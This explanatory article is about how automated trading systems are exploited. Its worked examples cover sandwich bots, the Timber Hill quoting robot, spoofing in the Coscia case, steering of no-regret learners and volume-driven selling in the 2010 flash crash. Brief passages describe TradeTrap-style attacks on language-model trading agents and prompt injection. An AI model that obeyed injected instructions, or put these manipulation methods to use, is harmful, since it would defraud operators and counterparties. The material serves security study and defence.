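# How automated trading systems are turned against their operators, and the security lessons

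## How automated trading systems decide, and what it means to exploit one

An automated trading system is software that chooses and places trades without a person approving each one. Trading firms use them to quote share prices, and cryptocurrency traders run them on blockchains. More recently, developers have built some around large language models, which take in news and market data as text. The operator is the person or firm that runs the system and bears its gains and losses. The decision logic is the set of rules, or the trained model, that turns what the system observes into trades and permissions.

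Operators let software trade without human review mainly for speed, but this creates a security problem. An outsider who can work out the software's decision logic and influence what it observes may be able to make it trade at a loss and profit from it. The outsider doesn't need a password, because it may be enough to place an order on a stock exchange or offer for sale a token they wrote.

UK and EU regulators define algorithmic trading in roughly the same way. The FCA's *algorithmic trading*, an entry in the UK financial regulator's handbook, requires an algorithm to set features of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with limited or no human intervention. ESMA's *Algorithmic trading* (2017), a published answer from the EU's securities regulator, excludes software that only alerts a human trader to an opportunity, as long as the trade is not then executed by an algorithm.

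Automated trading software repeats the same cycle in every market. It observes prices or other data, judges whether they offer an opportunity, sizes the trade, grants the permissions the trade needs, executes it and records the result. That record becomes part of the next observation, so a bad trade can distort later trades.

### The loop on a stock exchange

A stock exchange keeps an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell that are waiting to be matched. The highest offer to buy is the best bid, the lowest offer to sell is the best ask, and the gap between them is the spread. *When AI Trading Agents Compete* (2025) explains that traders mainly use limit orders, which wait in the book at a chosen price, and market orders, which trade immediately at the best available prices. A market maker is a trader that continuously offers both to buy and to sell, and earns the difference between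 its two prices.

*Market Making*, by the trading firm Optiver, gives a simple example. A market maker calculates from various inputs (the observing step) that a share is worth $100. It adds a margin for risk and posts a bid of $99.95 and an ask of $100.05, for 1,000 shares each. Posting the quotes gives anyone permission to trade against them until the software cancels them. If one investor sells 1,000 shares to the market maker and another buys 1,000 from it, the market maker earns ten cents a share, or $100.

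The firm is at risk between those two trades because it holds 1,000 shares whose price may fall, and the seller may have known something that the firm did not. Market makers respond by moving their quotes. In the standard approach, which *Robust Market Making* (2025) summarises, the software calculates a reservation price from its inventory and places its orders around that price. In *Axiomatic Market Making*, Feys (2026) derives a version in which the midpoint of the two quotes changes linearly with inventory. If the midpoint falls by one cent for every 1,000 shares held, the quotes in Optiver's example drop to $99.94 and $100.04 after the first trade.

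That one-cent move helps the market maker by attracting buyers and discouraging further sellers, but it also reveals the direction of the market maker's inventory. *Optimal Quoting under Adverse Selection and Price Reading* (Barzykin, Bergault and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "price reading" for this leakage through quotes, and reports that practitioners routinely face algorithms able to extract such signals.

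### The loop on a blockchain

A blockchain is a shared ledger to which a network of computers adds transactions in batches called blocks. Ethereum, the largest blockchain for running programs, adds a new block every 12 seconds. These programs, called smart contracts, are stored on the blockchain, can hold assets and run when someone calls them. One common type is the liquidity pool, which holds two or more tokens and trades them at a price set by a formula.

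Transactions usually wait in a public pool, the mempool, before they enter a block, and their order in the block affects who profits. A maximal extractable value (MEV) bot is a program that makes money from that order. Its best-known technique is the sandwich trade, in which the bot buys just before another person's pending purchase and sells just after it.

*Eliminating Sandwich Attacks with the Help of Game Theory* (2022) gives a numerical example. A pool holds 100 of token X and 100 of token Y and charges a 0.3% fee. A trader submits an order to swap 10 X for Y with a slippage tolerance of 1%, so the swap fails if the price worsens by more than that. The pool uses the usual formula, which keeps the product of the two reserves constant, so the trader expects about 9.07 Y and will accept no less than about 8.98. Before the trader's swap executes, a bot buys 0.524 Y for 0.529 X, which lowers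 the amount the trader receives almost exactly to that minimum. After the swap, the bot sells the Y at the higher price for 0.635 X, a profit of 0.106 X before the cost of getting its transactions into a block.

That trade shows each step of the loop. The program observes the pending swap and judges it, often by simulation, running the proposed transaction privately to see its result before sending it. It then picks a size. A larger first purchase would have made the trader's swap fail and left the bot holding tokens it did not want, which is why many operators stay below the theoretically optimal amount. Luo, Li and colleagues studied 2,052 Ethereum bots in *Light into Darkness*, a paper for the 2026 NDSS security symposium. They found that 72.4% of the bots did not trade the optimal amount, and that these earned 25.9% more on average than the bots that did.

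Under Ethereum's common token standard, an account can send tokens directly or approve another contract to take them (Yang, Yaish and colleagues, 2025, *Insecurity Through Obscurity*). The allowance is the amount that the other contract may still take. If a trade doesn't use the full allowance, the rest stays available unless the owner cancels it.

To execute a trade, the operator typically sends builders, the specialists who assemble blocks, a bundle of transactions on the understanding that all run in the given order or none does. More than four in five of the bots that Luo and colleagues studied used builders, partly because transactions in the public mempool are exposed to attack. But private channels do not guarantee secrecy. *No Place to Hide* (2026) documents seven sandwich bots, apparently under one owner, that carried out 30,607 attacks on transactions that had never entered the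 public mempool.

Finally, the operator records the new balances, the profit and any open allowances. There can be many balances to track. The highest-earning bot in Luo and colleagues' study, which they call Jared, held up to 824 different tokens at once.

### Where the bot's decisions are made

An MEV bot normally has two parts: a contract on the blockchain, which holds assets and trades, and a program on the operator's own computers. Luo and colleagues measured how the work is divided between them. They studied bots active between January 2023 and December 2024 that made sandwich trades, arbitrage trades (which profit from price differences between pools) or liquidations (forced sales of a borrower's collateral when its value falls too low). Together, the bots made about 2.5 million transactions and $40 million in profit.

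The researchers' tool, Apollo, finds each token transfer in a contract's compiled code and traces it back to the instructions that determined the amount and recipient. It found strategy logic of this kind in 506 contracts (24.7%). The other 1,546 (75.3%) only execute instructions from outside. For these contracts, the off-chain program finds the opportunity, selects the tokens and amounts, and puts the whole plan in the transaction's data.

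This saves operators money, since the network charges for every instruction a contract runs. But Luo and colleagues note that such a contract cannot query other contracts for live data during the trade. It has no built-in strategy for adjusting if conditions have changed since the simulation. Even among the 506 contracts with built-in logic, only 87 have a rule that reverses the trade when actual profit falls below a set share of the expected profit.

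The 75.3% figure is a poor guide to how well operators guard their contracts. Luo and colleagues count checks on the sender's identity as strategy logic, so taken literally, the figure would mean that all 1,546 contracts accept instructions from anyone. That seems unlikely for contracts whose holdings are publicly visible. Yang and colleagues searched 6,554 bots for calls that would let an outsider take assets, and flagged 1,046.

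The results are also somewhat uncertain for the 334 contracts whose owners had obfuscated the code (scrambled it to hinder analysis). Apollo classified all of them as containing strategy logic, using a neural network trained on artificially scrambled versions of readable bots. It reached 95.4% accuracy on a sample of 800 checked by hand. The obfuscated bots earned 32.7% more on average than the rest. Luo and colleagues take this as evidence that obfuscation protects profits, but more skilled operators may simply be more likely to obfuscate.

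### What counts as exploitation

An attacker exploits a trading system's decision logic by supplying inputs or counterparties that make the system lose its operator's money while working as built. The attack works because the logic rests on an assumption that the attacker can make false. A market maker's software may treat large orders as real demand. A bot may rely on a token to keep behaving as it did in the bot's simulation, an assumption relevant to the sandwich bot jaredfromsubway's loss to fake tokens in June 2026.

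A trader exploits an automated trading system by creating the condition it responds to and profiting from its predictable response. A better-informed trader who buys shares from a market maker just before good news also profits from a predictable quote, but that alone is not exploitation. Market makers widen their spreads to cover the risk of such trades. Exploitation in this sense may or may not be illegal, depending on the market and method.

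Three kinds of loss fall outside the definition. A thief who steals a private key, the secret that authorises transactions from an account, can send any order directly, bypassing the system's decision logic. Criminals also sell malicious software as trading bots; the victim's deposit goes to the seller, and the promised trading logic may not exist. Finally, some systems fail without an adversary, as when the US brokerage Knight Capital lost heavily because of its own faulty software in 2012.

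Some real attacks exploit both a bot's decision logic and an error in its code. Yang and colleagues identified 104 attacks, with losses of about $2.76 million, in which someone set up an apparent profit opportunity to lure a bot into dealing with a malicious contract. That contract then called back into the bot's contract and ordered it to hand over its tokens. The order succeeded because the bot's contract checked who had started the transaction, which was its own operator, instead of who was making the call. These cases belong to the subject because the attacker could not have passed the check without first making the bot trade.

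Language-model agents raise a similar difficulty. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) tested trading agents against several forms of manipulation, using historical US share data. Fake news that reaches an agent through its ordinary feeds fits the definition of exploitation well. Two other attacks, replacing the server that supplies the agent's data and altering the files that list its positions, would normally require a break-in first. The agent still processes the false data as designed, so what follows the break-in resembles exploitation even if the break-in itself is ordinary hacking.

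### What an attacker knows, controls and risks

An attacker on an exchange learns how a trading system sets its quotes by repeatedly sending small orders and watching how the quotes respond. Feys proves that observed quotes are enough to identify all three parameters of a quoting rule in the family he derives. The proof covers a single market maker that meets his assumptions. In a busy market with many anonymous participants, an outsider would have to separate one firm's reactions from everyone else's.

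Attackers can learn more about a bot on a blockchain, where anyone can read a contract's compiled code and full transaction history and look for weak checks on callers. Three-quarters of bots keep their strategy off-chain, but attackers can often infer it from the bots' behaviour and use it to choose what bait to publish. Luo and colleagues found five kinds of transaction that tend to attract bots, including large trades, trades in obscure new tokens and trades that offer unusually high fees. Another is a repeat attempt straight after a failed swap, since users often loosen their slippage tolerance in frustration. Sandwich opportunities of that type rose from 269 in the first half of 2023 to 9,315 in the second half of 2024.

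Attackers can also exploit the simulations that bots run. Every Ethereum-type network has an identifying number that contracts can read. Luo and colleagues suggest that ordinary traders use this number to stop bots from testing their transactions on a separate test network. A malicious contract could check the same number to appear profitable in the test and behave differently on the real network, unless the operator's simulation copies the real network's number.

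The attacker controls its own orders, tokens, contracts and published text. Yang and colleagues assume an attacker who can send transactions and deploy contracts, but cannot use other people's keys, break the blockchain or interfere with how builders assemble blocks. Some real attackers have had more power, notably those who produce blocks themselves.

Attackers can lose money too. A probing trade costs the spread, and another trader may fill an order the attacker meant to cancel. On a blockchain, a rival bot may take the bait and keep the profit. Flash loans, which a borrower takes out and repays within a single transaction, reduce the capital some attacks need. They help less when the bait must sit in public view until a bot responds, because the loan falls due before then.

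*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) analyzes 15 language-model trading agents. It lists attacks on information sources, tools and stored memory, as well as prompt injection, in which a language model follows instructions contained in text it was given as data. These attacks fit into the same loop as those on older systems.

| Step | What the system relies on | How an attacker can use it |
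|---|---|---|
| Observe | Order book, pending transactions, news | Place false orders, publish bait or plant false stories |
| Judge | Pricing rule, simulation, language model | Predict the rule, change behaviour after the simulation or inject instructions |
| Choose size | Inventory, pool reserves, expected profit | Make a losing trade look large and safe |
| Grant permissions | Open quotes, approvals, checks on callers | Trade against stale quotes, spend leftover allowances or pass a weak check |
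| Execute | Order of transactions, honest counterparties | Reorder or split a bundle, or act as the counterparty |
| Record | Positions, balances, agent memory | Force an unwanted position or corrupt the history behind the next decision |

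## Quoting rules a counterparty can predict

Moving quotes after a trade helps protect a market maker, but it becomes dangerous when a counterparty can cheaply trigger the moves. The counterparty can then push the quotes and trade a much larger quantity at the new prices. Two Norwegian day traders did this to a share-quoting robot in the winter of 2007–08, working through ordinary online brokers.

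### The Timber Hill robot

The Norwegian Supreme Court's judgment *HR-2012-00919-A* (2 May 2012) identifies the robot's operator as Timber Hill (Europe) AG, a firm specialising in automated trading. The robot usually acted as a market maker in each share throughout the day. When someone bought from it, it cancelled the rest of its offer and posted new quotes with higher bid and ask prices. When someone sold to it, it lowered both prices. It did this however few shares were traded, even when most of the quantity on offer remained.

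The two traders did not know each other. Each noticed the pattern by watching orders and trades in a few shares, guessed that a program was setting the prices, and found the same way to profit from it.

They began by buying a fairly large lot at Timber Hill's ordinary selling price, and saw from the trade confirmation that Timber Hill was on the other side. Next they bought a series of small lots, each with fewer shares than the robot was offering. The robot raised both its buying and selling prices after every purchase, so the traders carried on until its buying price was high enough to give them a profit. Then they sold everything back to the robot. Its prices fell as they sold, so the last shares fetched less than the first. They also did the reverse, selling a large lot, pushing the price down with small sales and then buying the shares back for less.

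The plan worked best in illiquid shares, such as the three in the case (Hafslund B, Wilh. Wilhelmsen and Odfjell B), because few other buyers and sellers disturbed the price. Even so, the traders had to finish the sequence quickly, often within a few minutes, before someone else broke the pattern, and they sometimes lost money.

Prosecutors charged one trader with 42 instances between 21 November 2007 and 31 March 2008, and the other with 30 between 9 January and 14 March 2008. Before brokers' fees, the first gained 243,000 kroner and the second 156,442 kroner, or between 5,000 and 6,000 kroner per instance. These gains were small for the amount of trading involved. Finextra's *Norwegian day traders accused of breaking Timber Hill algo and manipulating prices*, a press report from before the trial, gives the police count as more than 2,200 transactions.

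The Oslo exchange noticed early. Its surveillance system raised several automatic alarms, and on 14 March 2008 trading in Odfjell B became so heavy and volatile that the head of surveillance halted it. But the robot kept following the same rule for months. Judge Tønder, who dissented when a divided court upheld the traders' acquittal, pointed out that a human dealer would soon have noticed the steady losses and stopped. The program could not correct itself, so the losses continued until the people responsible for it at Timber Hill intervened and dropped the rule.

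### A worked example

Suppose a robot offers to buy up to 1,000 shares at 99 and sell up to 1,000 at 101. It moves both prices by 1 after every trade, whatever the size. A trader buys 1,000 shares, then four lots of 10, and sells everything back. The table compares this robot with one that moves both prices by 0.001 per share traded, so a 1,000-share trade still moves them by 1.

| Trader's order | Price if quotes move 1 per trade | Price if quotes move 0.001 per share |
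|---|---|---|
| Buy 1,000 | 101 | 101 |
| Buy 10 | 102 | 102 |
| Buy 10 | 103 | 102.01 |
| Buy 10 | 104 | 102.02 |
| Buy 10 | 105 | 102.03 |
| Sell 1,000 | 104 | 100.04 |
| Sell 40 | 103 | 99.04 |
| Trader's result | Profit of 2,980 | Loss of 1,079 |
| Robot's quotes afterwards | 102 and 104 | 99 and 101 |

Under the per-trade rule, all the profit comes from the large lot. Those 1,000 shares cost 101 each and sell for 104, a gain of 3,000. The other 40 shares lose a total of 20, which is the trader's entire cost of moving the price.

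A wider spread would slow the plan but not stop it. The trader needs two small purchases to make a profit when the opening quotes are 99 and 101, and ten when they are 95 and 105.

Under the per-share rule, the four small purchases raise the quotes by only 0.04 in total, so the trader has to sell the large lot for less than it cost.

The last row of the table shows the underlying fault. Under both rules, the robot ends with the same number of shares it started with. The per-share rule returns its quotes to their starting level, but the per-trade rule leaves them 3 higher because it counted five purchases and only two sales.

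### When price impact rules out a profitable round trip

A trade's price impact is its effect on the price. In *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*, Huberman and Stanzl (2004) worked out which forms of price impact make it impossible to profit from a round trip, a series of trades whose purchases and sales cancel out.

In their model, a trader sends market orders for one share at regular intervals. If the current quote is p, a trader who buys q shares pays p + P(q) per share. The next quote is p + U(q), adjusted for news. P is the trade's immediate effect on the price, and U is the part that lasts. In the worked example, p is the midpoint of the two quotes and P is 1 for any purchase. U is also 1 for any purchase under the per-trade rule, and 0.001q under the per-share rule.

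The result depends on several assumptions. The trader has no inside information but knows both functions, and can trade any quantity as often as needed. P and U do not change over time. News and other people's orders arrive at random, average out to zero and do not depend on what the trader does.

Huberman and Stanzl prove that under these conditions U must be linear: twice as many shares must move the price twice as far. (This holds exactly if other people's net orders are zero or follow a normal distribution; otherwise U can depart from a straight line, but only in ways that the trader expects to average out.) The proof works by giving a profitable plan against every other shape:

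- If a purchase moves the price further than a sale of the same size, the trader buys in several equal lots and then sells in the same lots.
- If one purchase of q shares moves the price further than q purchases of one share, the trader buys in lots of q and sells singly.
- If one purchase of q shares moves the price less than q single purchases, the trader buys singly and sells in lots of q.

Timber Hill's robot was vulnerable to the last of these plans. Under the per-trade rule in the example, ten single-share purchases cost 1,055 in total and raise the robot's buying price to 109. Selling all ten shares in one trade then brings in 1,090. The Oslo traders did better by buying most of their shares before pushing the price up.

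With enough trades, such plans can overcome any fixed spread, because the gain from a non-linear U grows with the square of the number of trades, while the cost of crossing the spread grows only in proportion to that number.

Even with a linear U, the immediate cost of trading has to be large enough. Huberman and Stanzl show that P(q) is large enough if it is at least half of U(q), provided that purchases and sales have equal and opposite effects. The per-share rule meets this condition, since P is 1 and half of U(1,000) is 0.5. Without the spread, the trader in the example would have made 1,001 instead of losing 1,079, because the robot sells all 1,000 shares at the old price before it moves its quotes. Showing too many shares has the same effect as quoting too narrow a spread. If the robot offered 3,000 shares on each side at 99 and 101, a trader could buy them all at 101, wait for the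 robot's buying price to rise to 102, and sell them back for a profit of 3,000.

The model assumes that other traders never respond to a price that someone has pushed up, which helps explain why the Oslo traders chose illiquid shares. In a busy share, other traders would probably sell to the robot at the raised price and push the price back down before the manipulator could sell.

Profitable round trips can become possible again if price impact changes over time, even when it is linear at every moment. Huberman and Stanzl give the example of a share that starts at 10. Each share bought raises the price by 1 in the first two periods, and trading has no effect on the price in the third. A trader who buys 10 shares at 20 each in the first period and 10 more at 30 in the second, then sells all 20 at 30 in the third, makes a profit of 100. Market-making software that reacted strongly to trades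 in quiet hours and weakly in busy ones could be exploited in the same way by anyone who knew when the change would come.

Software that quotes several related shares can also be exploited through the effect that trades in one share have on the price of another. Suppose that buying share A raises A by $1 and B by 50 cents, while buying B raises only B, by $1. Huberman and Stanzl describe a trader who buys three B, buys eight A, sells the three B and then sells the eight A, always one share at a time. The purchases of A raise the price of B by $4, so the trader earns $9 on B and loses $8 on A, for a profit of $1. To prevent this, buying A must move the price of B by as much as buying B moves the price of A. *Cross-impact and no-dynamic-arbitrage* (2016) reaches a similar conclusion for a broad class of models in which price impact fades over time.

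In the Oslo case, according to Judge Tønder, swings in one of the shares also affected the prices of DnB NOR Markets' derivatives, and the bank's head of derivatives contacted the exchange several times. No one is known to have profited from this side effect.

### Price impact that fades or flattens

In *No-dynamic-arbitrage and market impact*, Gatheral (2010) studied price impact that fades after a trade. He assumed a simple model of how prices move and required that no round trip make money on average. Under that requirement, the shape of the impact and the speed at which it fades constrain each other. If impact fades exponentially, it has to be linear in the quantity traded.

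These results conflict with much of the evidence from real markets. Guéant (2013) notes in *Permanent market impact can be nonlinear* that most empirical estimates point to a square-root relationship, in which four times the volume moves the price only twice as far. Combined with the theory, these estimates would suggest that markets are full of profitable round trips.

In Guéant's model, each extra share moves the price less as the trader's total executed volume grows. This allows a square-root relationship between the size of a large order and the price change it causes. But the price also depends on how far the trader has moved from the starting position, so undoing the trades takes the price back along the same path. The trader gains nothing on average and still pays trading costs.

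This suggests that a quoting rule does not have to be linear if it depends on positions instead of the number of trades. But a market maker cannot apply Guéant's model directly, because his function uses the volume that one trader has executed. On an anonymous exchange, the market maker may not be able to tell which orders come from the same trader. Its inventory is only a rough substitute, since it also reflects everyone else's trades.

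### Teaching a learning system to make mistakes

A robot with a fixed rule repeats its mistake until someone changes the program. An operator might instead use software that chooses among several quoting rules and learns to favour whichever has earned the most. But an opponent who understands how the software learns can sometimes exploit that too.

Researchers often judge learning algorithms by their regret. Suppose a program chooses one action from a fixed list in each of T rounds. Its regret is the total it would have earned from the best single action, minus the total it did earn:

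Regret = max over i of Σ r(i, t) − Σ r(i(t), t)

Here r(i, t) is the reward from action i in round t, i(t) is the action the program chose in that round, and both sums run over all T rounds. A no-regret learner is an algorithm whose expected regret grows more slowly than T, so its expected regret per round shrinks towards zero.

This protection is weaker than it sounds because the comparison is only with a single action repeated throughout. The comparison also takes the opponent's moves as given, as the definition in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) makes explicit. A different quoting rule would probably have attracted different orders, so low regret does not prove that a market maker's software chose well.

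*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that an opponent can get arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner, provided that the learner has no action that is always matched or beaten by some mixture of its other actions. The Stackelberg value is the most the opponent could earn per round by announcing a strategy in advance and letting the learner choose its best reply.

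The opponent can do even better against a mean-based learner, which almost always picks an action with one of the highest running totals. More precisely, if an action's total trails another's by more than γT, the learner picks it with probability at most γ, where γ shrinks towards zero as T grows. Several popular algorithms are mean-based, including Multiplicative Weights and standard variants of EXP3.

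The following game comes from Deng and colleagues' paper, with γ set at 0.01. Each cell gives the opponent's payoff and then the learner's.

| Opponent's move | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Mid | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent's Stackelberg value is 0. If the opponent announces that it will play Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Mid and the opponent loses 2. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, the opponent averages at most 0 however the learner replies.

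Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the learner plays whichever action has the highest running total. The opponent plays Top for the first 500 rounds. The learner settles on Left, whose total reaches 50, while Right stays at 0 and Mid falls to −500. The opponent earns nothing in these rounds, but it has pushed Mid's total far below the other two.

The opponent then switches to Bottom for the remaining 500 rounds. Left loses 1 a round, so its lead is gone after 50 rounds and the learner moves to Right. Mid is now the best action, earning 1 a round, but its total takes all 500 rounds to return to 0. The learner therefore stays on Right for about 450 rounds, and the opponent earns 2 in each of them. The opponent's total is about 900, although its Stackelberg value is 0.

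The learner still has no regret, because it ends with about 0 and no single action would have earned more over the full 1,000 rounds. Its mistake is visible only in the rounds when it played Right, where playing Mid would have earned it about 450 more.

The timing matters because if the game went on and the opponent kept playing Bottom, Mid's total would overtake Right's and the opponent would start losing 2 a round.

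### Why swap regret limits the gain

Swap regret is a stricter measure that catches this mistake. It compares what the program earned with what it would have earned by replacing every use of one action with another:

Swap regret = max over π of Σ [r(π(i(t)), t) − r(i(t), t)]

Here π is any rule that assigns a replacement to each action. In the example, replacing Right with Mid and keeping Left unchanged gives a swap regret of about 450. A no-swap-regret learner, whose expected swap regret grows more slowly than T, could not keep making that mistake as the game got longer.

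Deng and colleagues prove that an opponent can earn no more than the Stackelberg value per round against such a learner, apart from an amount that becomes negligible over time. If the learner has almost no swap regret, Right must be close to its best reply to the opponent's overall mixture of moves in the rounds when the learner played Right. The opponent could therefore have announced that mixture in advance and received the same reply, so it earned no more than the Stackelberg value in those rounds. The same argument applies to every other action. Operators can get this protection by using a known method to convert a no-regret algorithm into a no-swap-regret one.

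The opponent also can't gain more than the Stackelberg value when the learner has only two actions, because low regret then guarantees low swap regret. The same is true in a constant-sum game, where whatever one side wins the other loses.

When two parties trade a share, one side's cash gain is the other's loss, so the constant-sum result suggests that teaching a learning market maker would bring the counterparty no extra profit. In practice, the payoffs may not sum to a constant, because the market maker also earns money from other customers and the counterparty may hold derivatives whose value depends on the share price. Deng and colleagues' results concern abstract games, and they did not test the strategy on a market.

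In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (2017), Braverman, Mao and colleagues studied a setting closer to trading, in which a seller repeatedly auctions an item to a buyer whose bids come from a learning algorithm. The buyer's valuation varies from round to round, and the seller knows only how likely each value is. As Deng and colleagues summarise the results, the seller can always earn at least the best revenue available from a one-off auction. If the buyer's algorithm is mean-based, the seller can design the auction to earn more. But Braverman and colleagues prove that some no-regret algorithms hold the seller to roughly the one-off revenue, so the buyer can protect itself by choosing one of them.

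An attacker would not need to know exactly which algorithm the software used. The opponent in Deng and colleagues' work follows a fixed schedule that works against any mean-based learner. It does need to know the learner's possible actions and payoffs, and how long the game will last. On a real market, it would probably have to find out some of this through test trades. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* considers a learner that responds to such exploration by setting itself a regret budget, within which it is free to act against the opponent's probing.

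Finding the most profitable schedule is a harder problem. Deng and colleagues describe it as steering the learner's running totals, and conjecture that the best schedule needs no more stages than the learner has actions, either played once or repeated as a cycle. They left open whether the best schedule can be computed, and how. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) studies how hard such strategies are to compute.

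## False orders and trading volume

The Oslo traders moved Timber Hill's quotes with real trades. Other trading software reacts to orders still waiting in the book. Faking these orders often costs less than making real trades, because a trader can cancel an order before anyone fills it. Spoofing means placing orders one intends to cancel, so that others misread supply or demand.

### Why algorithms read the order book

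The orders waiting in the book give a rough forecast of the next price move. If buyers want many shares at $10.00 and sellers offer only a few at $10.01, a handful of purchases will use up the offer and push the price higher. Software often reduces this to one number, the order-book imbalance. Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *TradeGauntlet*, a simulator for testing controls on trading agents, use the usual formula:

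I = (B − A) / (B + A)

B is the total quantity waiting to buy and A is the total waiting to sell. The imbalance runs from −1, when there are only sellers, to 1, when there are only buyers.

Suppose a program buys when the imbalance is above 0.1 and sells when it is below −0.1. A spoofer wants to buy 50 shares cheaply and has a small order for them at the front of the buy queue.

| Stage | Waiting to buy | Waiting to sell | Imbalance | Program's signal |
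|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small buy order in place | 600 | 400 | 0.20 | Buy |
| Spoofer adds an order to sell 1,000 | 600 | 1,400 | −0.40 | Sell |
| Program sells 50 to the spoofer | 550 | 1,400 | −0.44 | Sell |
| Spoofer cancels the large order | 550 | 400 | 0.16 | Buy |

The spoofer now owns 50 shares and can repeat the trick in the other direction to sell them at a higher price. Each extra share in the false order has less effect than the one before. An order to sell 2,000 shares would have taken the imbalance to −0.60, and doubling it to 4,000 would have taken the imbalance only to −0.76.

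Imbalance predicts prices better for some stocks than for others. Nandi and colleagues measured this in five Nasdaq stocks on 21 June 2012, using the three best prices on each side of the book. For each unit of imbalance, Microsoft's midpoint rose by 0.479 half-spreads over the next second and Intel's by 0.348. The figures for Apple, Amazon and Google were 0.032 or less. Microsoft and Intel usually had a spread of one tick, the smallest price step the exchange allows, whereas the other three had spreads of several ticks.

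These results come from a single day's trading more than a decade ago, so they are only a rough guide to today's markets. Even Microsoft's effect was too small to cover the half-spread a trader pays to cross the spread. The signal is probably more useful to a market maker deciding whether to move its quotes, or to a trader who has to buy anyway and is choosing when.

### Michael Coscia's decoy orders

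In August 2011, the US trader Michael Coscia began using two custom-built programs to trade futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), the Seventh Circuit appeal judgment that upheld his conviction, describes one round of trading in copper futures. Prices are in the exchange's units, where 5 is one tick.

1. Coscia placed a small order to sell five contracts at 32755, above the market price.
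2. He placed large buy orders at 32740, then 32745, then 32750, which made demand appear to be rising.
3. Another trader bought the five contracts at 32755.
4. Coscia then reversed the pattern. He placed an order to buy five contracts at 32750, and large orders to sell a total of 184 contracts at 32770 and then 32765.
5. Another trader sold him five contracts at 32750, and his software immediately cancelled the large orders.

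The whole round took about two-thirds of a second and earned one tick on five contracts. Coscia repeated it tens of thousands of times over ten weeks and made $1.4 million. He placed more than 450,000 large orders, so he earned about $3 per order.

The programs' designer, Jeremiah Park, testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy". Park took this to mean that the large orders should provoke a reaction from other algorithms. The software cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually milliseconds, or as soon as part of a large order traded or the small order traded in full.

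These rules kept Coscia's risk low even though his large orders at times exposed him to as much as $50 million. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61% of his small orders traded, compared with 0.08% of his large ones. According to one analysis presented at the trial, 0.57% of his large orders stayed in the market for more than a second, while 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders did. *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading* (2020), which presents a mathematical model of when false orders are profitable, supports the idea that a spoofer risks little if the false order is unlikely to trade.

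Coscia did not need to know anyone's code. He said in a deposition that he had watched the screen and noticed more trading when one side of the market was larger than the other.

Three of the firms on the other side described their losses at the trial. A witness from Citadel said the firm lost $480 in 400 milliseconds. Teza Technologies lost $10,000 in an hour, and the witness from XTX Markets estimated that his firm had "probably lost low hundreds of thousands of dollars". Witnesses also testified that the large orders had tricked algorithms and driven some traders out of the market.

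The total loss is uncertain. It was impractical to calculate because trading was anonymous and involved thousands of trades across many counterparties, so the Seventh Circuit accepted Coscia's gain as a reasonable substitute.

### Trading volume as a signal

Trading software also uses volume, the quantity traded. Someone selling a very large position usually splits it into small orders to avoid pushing the price down. Sellers often set the pace by selling a fixed share of the market's recent volume, assuming that a busy market can absorb more. That assumption fails when traders who do not want to keep their contracts repeatedly pass the same ones to each other.

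A program of this kind was running on 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by staff of the US futures and securities regulators, the CFTC and SEC, describes a program that was selling a large number of E-mini futures, which track the S&P 500 share index. It was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, without regard to price or time.

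The report did not name the seller, but the Los Angeles Times (2010) reported that officials had confirmed it was the asset manager Waddell & Reed. The Dow Jones index fell more than 600 points within 15 minutes as computerised traders stopped trading, but finished the day only 347 points down. Waddell & Reed said it was one of perhaps 250 investors trading the contract that day and had not intended to disrupt the market, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

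Gary Gensler, then chairman of the CFTC, said that much of the day's volume came from high-frequency traders and other market makers passing positions back and forth within seconds. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that the regulator's economists called this "hot potato volume". To absorb the large sale, the market needed buyers willing to hold the contracts for longer.

Repeated trading of the same contracts can speed up a sell program that sets its pace by volume. Suppose the program sells 9% of the previous minute's volume, and other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute. The program starts by selling 900. If each of those contracts changes hands five times within the minute, counting the program's own sale, total volume rises to 14,500 and the program sells 1,305 in the next minute. It sells 1,487 the minute after that, and under these assumptions the pace levels off at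 about 1,636 a minute. But if each contract changed hands 12 times, every contract sold would add more than one to the next minute's sales, and the program would keep accelerating until it ran out of contracts.

An attacker could exploit such a rule by selling first, creating extra volume to make the program sell faster, and buying back after the price fell. The attacker could create volume by trading between accounts they control, which is illegal in US futures markets. There is no evidence that anyone did this to Waddell & Reed's program. The rapid trading Gensler described could have sped up the program's sales without anyone intending it.

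Whether spoofing contributed to the crash is disputed. In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded the same futures from his home in London. They alleged that his large sell orders that day had helped create the imbalance that preceded the crash. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, but this did not settle how much his orders had affected the market. Regulators had explained the crash in their 2010 report without mentioning him. Sarao also spoofed on many other days when no crash followed, so his orders alone are unlikely to have caused the crash. They could still have made it worse by misleading trading software that relied on the order book.

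### What happens in simulated markets

Real order data rarely show what a trader intended or how prices would have moved without a false order. Researchers can measure the effect on prices in a simulation by running the same market with and without a spoofer.

Xintong Wang and Michael Wellman built an influential model of this kind. Their simulated traders buy and sell one asset, and each trader has only imperfect observations of its changing underlying value. Some traders ignore the order book, while others use it to estimate how likely an order at each price is to trade. A spoofer places large buy orders just below the best bid to make demand look stronger.

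Wang and Wellman let traders choose whether to learn from the order book and looked for stable outcomes, in which no trader would gain much by switching. Without a spoofer, traders who learned from the book made prices more accurate and increased the market's total gains from trade. A spoofer misled these traders, which moved prices away from the underlying value and reduced the total gains. Learning from the book could still be worthwhile despite the spoofer, so the market remained vulnerable to spoofing.

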